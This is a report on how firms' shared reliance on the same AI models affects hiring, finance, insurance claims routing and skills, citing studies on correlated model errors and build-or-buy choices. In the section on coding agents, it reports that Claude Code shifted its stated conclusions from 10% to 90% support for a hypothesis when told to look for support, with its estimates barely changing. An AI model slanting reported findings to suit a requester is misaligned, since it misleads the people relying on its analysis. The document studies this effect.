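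Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two competing firms can both adopt a hiring algorithm that is more accurate than their own evaluators and end up worse off. Such an algorithm exists, however accurate the evaluators are, if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than that list's runner-up. Second, the firm that hires second must do better on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

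The effect is usually small. In this example, each firm loses about half a per cent, and only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm does better with its own evaluators when its rival uses the algorithm, and above it both firms gain from sharing. The paper's examples include a loss of about 4% with two firms and a difference of 0.551 against 0.552 with three. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect, and in one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better using the same list as its rival.

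The paradox can arise when a general model is only slightly more accurate than good bespoke methods, as general models for tables often are. If a general model is much better than what firms could build themselves, as language models often are for text, sharing it probably improves everyone's decisions.

Later research has found limits to the harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market where firms receive shared advice, and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in that setting. Hedden and Raghavan cite a related result that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one self-interested firms reach. That bound allows a large loss, but they expect the gap to be much smaller outside unusual cases. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly when firms account for rivals using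 the same algorithm instead of simply following its recommendations. For instance, a small employer might skip the top candidates, whom larger rivals will probably hire, and interview people further down the list.

A shared system could also combine the information that separate firms would have had. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that a shared ranking based on the average of all firms' independent estimates produced the best hires. Separate rankings did almost as well, and a single shared estimate did worst. But competing firms have little reason to give their private judgements to a common system, so a single shared estimate is the more realistic case.

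Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that, if everyone follows one system, an option that gets poor results in its first few trials may never be tried again. Separate systems are more likely to retry it. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, groups that learned separately identified the better of two options more often than one group that shared all its information. Large platforms reduce this problem by deliberately trying options that look less promising.

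### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Firms that choose different language models are less independent than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more answer choices, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

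Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. The researchers tested models available by early 2025, so today's models may make even more similar mistakes if the link with accuracy still holds.

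To see what this means for applicants, Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated markets in which every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its list. With 20 firms:

| How firms rank applicants | Share of applicants no firm interviews |
|---|---|
| All use the same model | 75% |
| Each uses a randomly chosen model | About 20% |
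| Each ranks at random, independently | 0.3% |

Using different models therefore prevents most, but far from all, of the exclusion that a single model causes. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so these rejections are not necessarily all errors.

When Kim and colleagues limited each firm to one hire, the results were more favourable to similar models. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from one of five companies, because the models' accuracy outweighed the similarity of their mistakes. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. Applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they preferred when all firms used the same model, since the firms competed for the same people. These results fit the hiring theory. However, the market was simulated, and people had rated only 450 of the 1,800 pairs of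 résumés and jobs.

Research by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different language models give much more similar answers on creative tasks than different people do. Two retailers that ask different models for a slogan may therefore get more similar suggestions than if each had asked an employee.

### The same agent can reach different conclusions

Agents do longer tasks and make many choices along the way, so two runs of the same agent can differ. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* by running Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each, with the same data and instructions. The agents studied whether higher immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied.

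Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code's were more varied. A run of Claude Code tried 53 statistical models on average, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. The estimates were broadly similar in all three groups, but Claude Code's clustered more closely around zero. The margin of error included zero for 77% of its estimates, compared with 59% of the human teams'. On a measure that combined several survey questions, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction, which suggests a shared tendency.

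When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that reported support rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. Two competing firms could therefore ask the same agent whether to enter a market and get opposite answers because one firm's instructions hinted at the answer it wanted. Their decisions would then differ, but not because one firm had better information. The experiment involved academic research, however, and firms would probably do more checking before a business decision with more money at stake.

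### Shared models in finance

In financial markets, using the same methods as competitors directly reduces profits. A trading signal is a pattern that helps predict prices, and it loses value as more investors trade on it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how long a signal stays profitable:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which the signal would fade anyway, and δ is the extra decay caused by investors who use AI. δ rises with the share of investors using AI and with the similarity of their predictions. If θ is 0.012 a month and no one uses AI, the half-life is about 58 months. If 70% of investors use AI and the correlation between their signals is 0.6, the half-life falls to about 18 months, so δ is about 0.027. Halving the correlation, with everything else unchanged, would raise the half-life to about 27 months.

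These figures come from a model, and the paper does not test them against funds' actual returns. Meng and Chen report that investors' portfolios became 42% more alike in a simulation that they adjusted to match patterns in US regulatory filings. AI has plausibly shortened the life of signals, since competition has always eroded trading profits, but the paper provides little evidence that the effect is as large as the formula suggests.

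The model also shows how a technology can benefit customers more than the firms that buy it. Each investor has to spend on AI to keep up, but if they all use similar systems, none earns extra returns. Prices may become more accurate, though, which helps others who rely on them.

Regulators are more concerned about sudden losses. Meng and Chen cite the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, among those that emphasise how AI could amplify extreme losses and link institutions' risks. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading programs responded to one large sale and erased about $1 trillion of market value within minutes. Those programs predated foundation models, so firms can behave alike without sharing one. Outside suppliers now provide more than half of the AI systems that matter most to British financial firms, but that share does not show whether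 the firms buy the same systems.

### Do data, instructions and choice of model keep firms different?

The usual reply to worries about monoculture is that firms can use the same technology differently, by choosing another model, writing their own instructions or supplying their own data. Researchers have tested some of these differences much more than others.

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence on the choice of model. Using different models reduces the overlap in errors a good deal but does not eliminate it. Many firms may miss this benefit because business spending on models is concentrated on a few suppliers. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work by Raghavan suggesting that a firm may do better with a less accurate model that its rivals do not use. This is more likely when the firm's success depends on being different, as in advertising or drug discovery, where only one company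 can patent a compound. It is much less likely in customer service, where giving the same correct answer as a competitor does no harm.

The evidence on instructions is mixed. When Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to take the role of a researcher with anti-immigration views, the agents chose different methods, but their overall estimates and conclusions did not change. Only the direct instruction to find support changed Claude Code's conclusions. Ordinary differences in wording may therefore make firms' work look more varied without making their predictions independent.

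A firm's own data should do more to keep predictions different, especially with tabular models. Two lenders that use the same model but give it data on different past borrowers will score the same applicant differently. The fewer past borrowers a lender has, the more its scores depend on what the shared model learned in pretraining, so small lenders could be more alike than large ones. None of the studies discussed here tested this or followed competing firms before and after they adopted the same model.

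Hedden and Raghavan call for natural experiments, in which outside events change how many firms rely on the same algorithm. A model's retirement could be one. When OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, every firm still using it will have to switch models at about the same time. Researchers could compare those firms' decisions on similar cases before and after the switch. If their decisions shift in the same direction, the shared model was influencing them despite differences in their data and instructions.

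## What must a firm be able to do if it no longer trains its own models?

A firm that stops training its own models still has to do most of the work around them, and judging the results can become harder because nobody at the firm made the model. Suppose, for example, that a home insurer receives 100,000 claims a year (an illustrative figure). Each claim contains a form, the customer's account of the damage and sometimes a repair estimate. Clerks send simple losses to fast payment, ordinary ones to an adjuster, and claims involving injuries, major structural damage or suspected fraud to a specialist. The insurer wants a language model to choose the route instead.

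### Choosing the task and preparing the data

Routing is a better first task than predicting a claim's final cost, because an experienced employee can check a route within minutes, while the final cost may not be known for a year. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, made a similar choice for product warranties. Their model uses the customer's complaint and the cause of the fault to suggest a repair, which helps an adjuster decide. They kept the financial modelling separate.

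If an insurer's clerks cost $40 an hour and spend six minutes routing each of 100,000 claims a year, routing costs $400,000 a year, which is the most the insurer can save in clerks' time. Before building anything, the insurer should also measure how often the clerks choose the right route, so that it can compare the new system with them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 AI agents in use or on trial and found that only 39% compared their agent with existing software or human work.

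A language model can read the claim as the customer wrote it, so the insurer doesn't have to turn it into columns. But, as with the churn model, the insurer has to remove anything that arrived after the decision, such as the adjuster's notes and the final payment in a closed file. It also has to give the language model the policy wording that applied on the day of the damage, which may differ from the current version.

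### Writing the test

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who work on products that use language models, mostly rented ones. They distinguish the quality a team cares about, the way it measures that quality and the score it will accept. The insurer might care that injured customers reach a specialist, measure the share of injury claims that the model sends there, and require at least 99%.

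Checking that last number takes a lot of data. If a model makes no mistakes on n claims, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the insurer needs about 300 injury claims without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%. If injuries occur in 1% of claims, a random sample would need about 30,000 claims to include that many. Picking injury claims from the archive takes much less work.

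Past routing decisions make poor test labels because they include the clerks' mistakes. Two experienced adjusters could instead label each test claim separately. If they disagree on 8% of claims, no model can agree with both of them on more than 92%, and the insurer has to settle on a routing standard before it attributes the disagreements to the model.

The answer key also matters in Mo and colleagues' results. They fine-tuned a small open-weight model on past warranty claims, and its proposal nearly matched the repair on record in about 80% of the cases they evaluated. It did much better than general models without fine-tuning. But they found that fine-tuning taught the model the company's format and categories, so part of its lead probably comes from wording answers as the company does. A match also shows only that the model agrees with past practice, and the recorded repair may not have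 been the best one.

Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no test set and relied on live experiments and user feedback. The teams that built one often began with a small collection of questions and approved answers, then added real requests that experts had reviewed. Two teams needed months to collect and label their data.

### Choosing, replacing and connecting the model

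The interviewed teams usually tried the strongest models they could get and kept the one that did best on their task. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, and 14 did no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Teams said the cost of running a model was negligible next to the pay of the doctors or engineers it assisted, and that they would have to repeat any fine-tuning whenever the model changed. The interviews date from 2025 and cover teams whose agents were already in use or on trial, so they are weak evidence about projects that failed.

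A newer model can make a working system worse. One team kept an old model running beside its replacement because the team's instructions and tests depended on the old model's behaviour. The insurer can run the old and new models on the same 1,000 test claims and look only at the claims that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 36, and the new model is right on 24 of them. Its lead of 12 claims is twice the standard error, so it is probably better. Adjusters should still read the 12 claims that only the new model got wrong. If two of them are injury claims that it sent to fast payment, the insurer should not switch yet.

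The model then needs access to the insurer's policy records. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) lists six places where projects stall: data, access rights, security, governance, working habits and running costs. Costa works for HCLTech, an IT services company, and the list comes largely from professional experience. Access rights matter because a clerk who isn't allowed to open medical reports shouldn't be able to get their contents by asking the model. The teams Pan and colleagues studied handled this by giving an agent the same permissions as its user. Some also let agents read records but not change them.

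### Deciding who acts on a prediction

The insurer can let the model's route stand unless a check is worth its cost. A person should look at the claim if

p × L > H

where p is the probability that the route is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong route and H is the cost of a check. If a check costs $6 and a wrong fast payment costs $300 on average, a person should look whenever p is above 2%. If a wrong route for an injury claim costs $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.06%. The insurer would need about 5,000 injury claims without a miss to show an error rate that low, so a person should check all of them.

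*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) recommends a similar rule for patients' messages. Staff would review every message that a model labels urgent or on which models disagree. Software might eventually accept low-risk cases on its own, with audits.

Estimating p, the chance that the model is wrong, is the hard part, and a model's own statement of confidence is a weak basis for it. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, bases confidence on experts' decisions instead. Its model works out which successive treatments a cancer patient has had. Clinicians review the least-supported cases first, and their decisions go back to the model as precedents. The results reported so far come from simulations on 136 patients. In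 insurance, if adjusters had confirmed the model's route in 199 of 200 similar claims, p would be about 0.5% and the payment could go ahead. If they had confirmed it in only 190, p would be 5% and a person should review the claim.

Insurers have no established rule for when low confidence or complexity should trigger human review. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) still lists this question as a topic for research.

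### Watching for failure

Customers who are overpaid rarely complain, so complaints are a poor way to detect errors. If a firm processes 70,000 claims a year without checking them, auditing a random 2% would take 1,400 checks and cost $8,400 a year. If the error rate rose from 2% to 5%, the audit would find about six errors a month instead of two.

Finding the cause of a problem is often harder than noticing it. Van der Maden and colleagues describe teams that collect test results but can't tell whether the instructions, the document search or the model is at fault. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) offers one remedy, a customer-service system that logs each request's intended route, the rules that applied, the scores of the documents it found and the reasons for the final decision, so staff can see which step went wrong. The logs also provide cases for human review and later tests, but they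 don't change the live system automatically. If the insurer's log shows that the model read an outdated policy, buying a better model would not help.

### Does a firm lose its judgement when it stops building?

Much of this work calls for people who understand models, and a firm may lose them when it stops training its own. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) is the classic account of this problem. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. A firm gains much of this ability as a by-product of its own research, because people learn more easily when they already know something related. Hiring experts or consultants replaces it only partly, since they don't know the firm's routines and needs.

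Cohen and Levinthal also describe an extreme case they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer notice which advances matter, and the longer it waits, the more it costs to catch up. An insurer that disbanded its modelling team might not notice that a test file contained the final payments, or that a supplier's one-point lead was due to chance.

How far this applies to general models depends on how much expertise they require. According to the same paper, a firm's own research adds most to its absorptive capacity when outside knowledge is hard to learn and not designed for the firm's needs. If anyone could use that knowledge without special expertise, the firm's research would add nothing. Using a general model now takes little expertise, but judging how well it works still takes a good deal. Testing is therefore the skill most worth keeping, and a firm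 can practise it without training models. The firm could also keep one bespoke model for comparison, which would cost about $50,000 a year on the retailer's figures.

Two studies that Castellacci reviews fit the worry about lost skill. In French data, firms that develop AI are still more productive after researchers adjust for the kinds of firms that choose to do so, while the advantage of firms that buy AI does not remain. Among more than 3,000 European firms, those that build AI typically also buy it. But comparing builders with buyers does not show what happens to a firm that stops building its own AI.

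Buying models could instead free specialists for better work, as Castellacci expects when a product that a firm maintains itself becomes cheap to buy. By the retailer's figures, 20 bespoke models cost about $1 million a year before computing, and adapting a general model to the same tasks costs $200,000. The difference would pay for a little over two engineers. These engineers could write tests and check data for many tasks, but only if the firm keeps them.

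### What has happened to technical jobs?

Job advertisements suggest that employers are asking for different skills. In *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026) analysed more than 150,000 English-language advertisements from 2018 to 2025. Mentions of prompt engineering (writing instructions for models), fine-tuning and model validation rose sharply after 2021, while mentions of data entry and manual coding fell.

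Few employers have created a separate job for this work. *Prompt Engineer* (2025) found that fewer than 0.5% of advertisements across five data and AI roles were for prompt engineers. Those jobs also involved testing and deploying the finished system, much the same tasks as the insurer's.

Overall demand for technical staff has fallen. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (2025) shows job advertisements declining after mid-2022, most steeply for computer jobs, even as more of them listed generative AI skills. The decline began a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so generative AI can't explain its start. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites UK research in which demand for AI roles grew by 21% between 2018 and 2024. In South Korea, by contrast, advertisements for IT jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% were for beginners. The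 paper also notes that AI's effect on junior hiring is hard to isolate.

Having fewer beginners could also become a problem for the insurer. Its tests depend on experienced adjusters, who probably developed their judgement on the simple claims the model would now handle.

Direct evidence on data scientists whose firms stopped training models is scarce. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses more than 188 million job advertisements to distinguish firms hiring for different jobs from firms rewriting the duties of the same jobs, which a simple count would mix up. But advertisements can't show how a firm redeploys its existing employees, which is what evidence for the argument about freed specialists would have to show.

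### A typology of AI use

Castellacci's typology, published in November 2026, classifies each application by whether the firm built or bought the AI and whether the use is new to the market or only to the firm:

| | New only to the firm | New to the market |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm builds the AI** | Internalisation | AI innovation |
| **Firm buys the AI** | Adoption | Co-invention |

An insurer that buys a standard claims router is an adopter. If it builds its own equivalent because medical details must stay in-house, that is internalisation. Castellacci's example of co-invention is a broker that buys language models, combines them into a claims-sorting service and sells it to clients. The full typology has 36 types because it also distinguishes three purposes (efficiency, winning customers and research) and three technologies (prediction from structured data, perception and generation).

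Castellacci expects imitation and commoditisation to push firms back towards plain adoption. Imitation ends co-invention because the broker's service is no longer new once a rival copies it. Once a system becomes a commodity, a firm has little reason to maintain its own when it can buy one for much less, so internalisation ends too. Small firms suffer most from imitation, since the applications they can afford are also the cheapest to copy. Building their own systems would protect them, but they usually lack the specialists and infrastructure to do so.

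Castellacci presents these trajectories as conjecture, and one of the typology's examples is evidence against them. KPMG's competitors can buy the software behind its migration assistant, but they don't have KPMG's archive. A small firm with unusual records or close customer relationships may keep its advantage longer than the theory suggests.

Building AI applications in-house remains common where staff know the method well. A US government register lists 3,611 AI applications at federal agencies. Of those with a recorded source, agencies bought 37%, built 36% and developed the rest jointly with contractors. They built 52% of the applications that predict from structured data, but only 15% of those that interpret images and other sensor data. Agencies face stricter data rules than most companies, so companies probably buy more.

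### When AI makes software cheaper to build

The insurer also has to decide whether to buy the software around the model or build it. Software shares fell in early 2026 partly because investors feared that companies would use AI coding agents to write their own software and cancel their subscriptions. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, thinks this fear was overstated for most kinds of business software.

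By a common rule of thumb, running and maintaining software accounts for 60% to 80% of its total cost. If development is 30% of the cost and AI coding agents cut it by 80%, while cutting everything else by 20%, the total falls by only 38%. Software vendors can use the same agents to improve their products.

Klotz examines seven factors: cost, differentiation from rivals, how specific the software is to the firm, dependence on a vendor, speed, quality and compliance, and the firm's own capability. They lead to different advice for four kinds of software:

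| Kind of software | Example at the insurer | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, generic and lightly regulated | Dashboard of daily claims | Build |
| Specific to the firm and lightly regulated | Tool that plans adjusters' visits | Consider building first |
| Standard but heavily regulated | Financial reporting | Buy |
| Complex and critical | Core policy and claims system | Buy, perhaps build extensions |

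It is hard to say whether the insurer should build or buy the claims router. The router is specific to the insurer, which favors building it, but a regulator may want to know why a claim went to the fraud team, and established vendors are better prepared to document the reason. A reasonable compromise is to buy the core system, rent the model, and build the routing rules and tests.

In Klotz's analysis, a firm that can't direct coding agents and check their work should buy, even if the other factors favor building. But a firm that only buys may not develop the skills to evaluate its purchases. Cohen and Levinthal raised the same concern in an earlier setting. Building also makes a firm dependent on outside suppliers, since coding agents usually run on their models. If every insurer can build a good tool cheaply, the tool won't give any of them an advantage over the others.

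Nobody has tested this framework on actual decisions. It also reflects what coding agents could do in early 2026. They have improved since, so building is probably now the better choice in more cases.

### Which firms gain from AI?

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether access to models or the way a firm organises its work limits its gains from AI. It reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Every start-up received model credits, access to leading models and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

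The start-ups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than those that did not, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for workers did not change, and their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower. Both groups had the same models and training, so the difference must come from knowing where to use the models.

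The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of start-ups, so a typical start-up probably gained much less than the average. New companies also have few old routines to change, so an established insurer may find the same advice harder to follow. The experiment also does not show that access is unimportant, because every group had it.

Other experiments did vary access. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that service agents with an AI assistant on Alibaba's shopping platform worked faster and received higher ratings, with little change in how often customers had to come back. But the best agents replied more slowly at some stages when they used it, and more of their customers came back immediately. The average hides this, so the insurer should check a model's effect on its best adjusters separately. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found sizeable gains when a large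 online retailer added generative AI to particular workflows. The same technical team built all of these applications, so the gains reflect that team's skill as well as access to a model.

Consultants and vendors often cite a more pessimistic estimate that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots have no measurable effect on profit. Costa also uses this figure, which comes from MIT's Project NANDA and draws on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the pilots. Many firms also never measure a baseline, so some pilots may have had effects that weren't measured.

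Reorganising work matters partly because it can reduce hand-offs between people and software. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models production as a sequence of steps, and finds that firms use AI for fewer of the steps it could do when those steps are scattered through the sequence. Suppose an insurance claim goes through five steps of three minutes each, AI can do three of them, and a person spends two minutes checking the work each time it comes back from the AI. If the AI does the first, third and fifth steps, the insurer saves nine minutes but spends six on checks. If the insurer can reorder the work so that the AI's steps are consecutive, it needs only one check, and the net saving rises from three minutes to seven with the same model.
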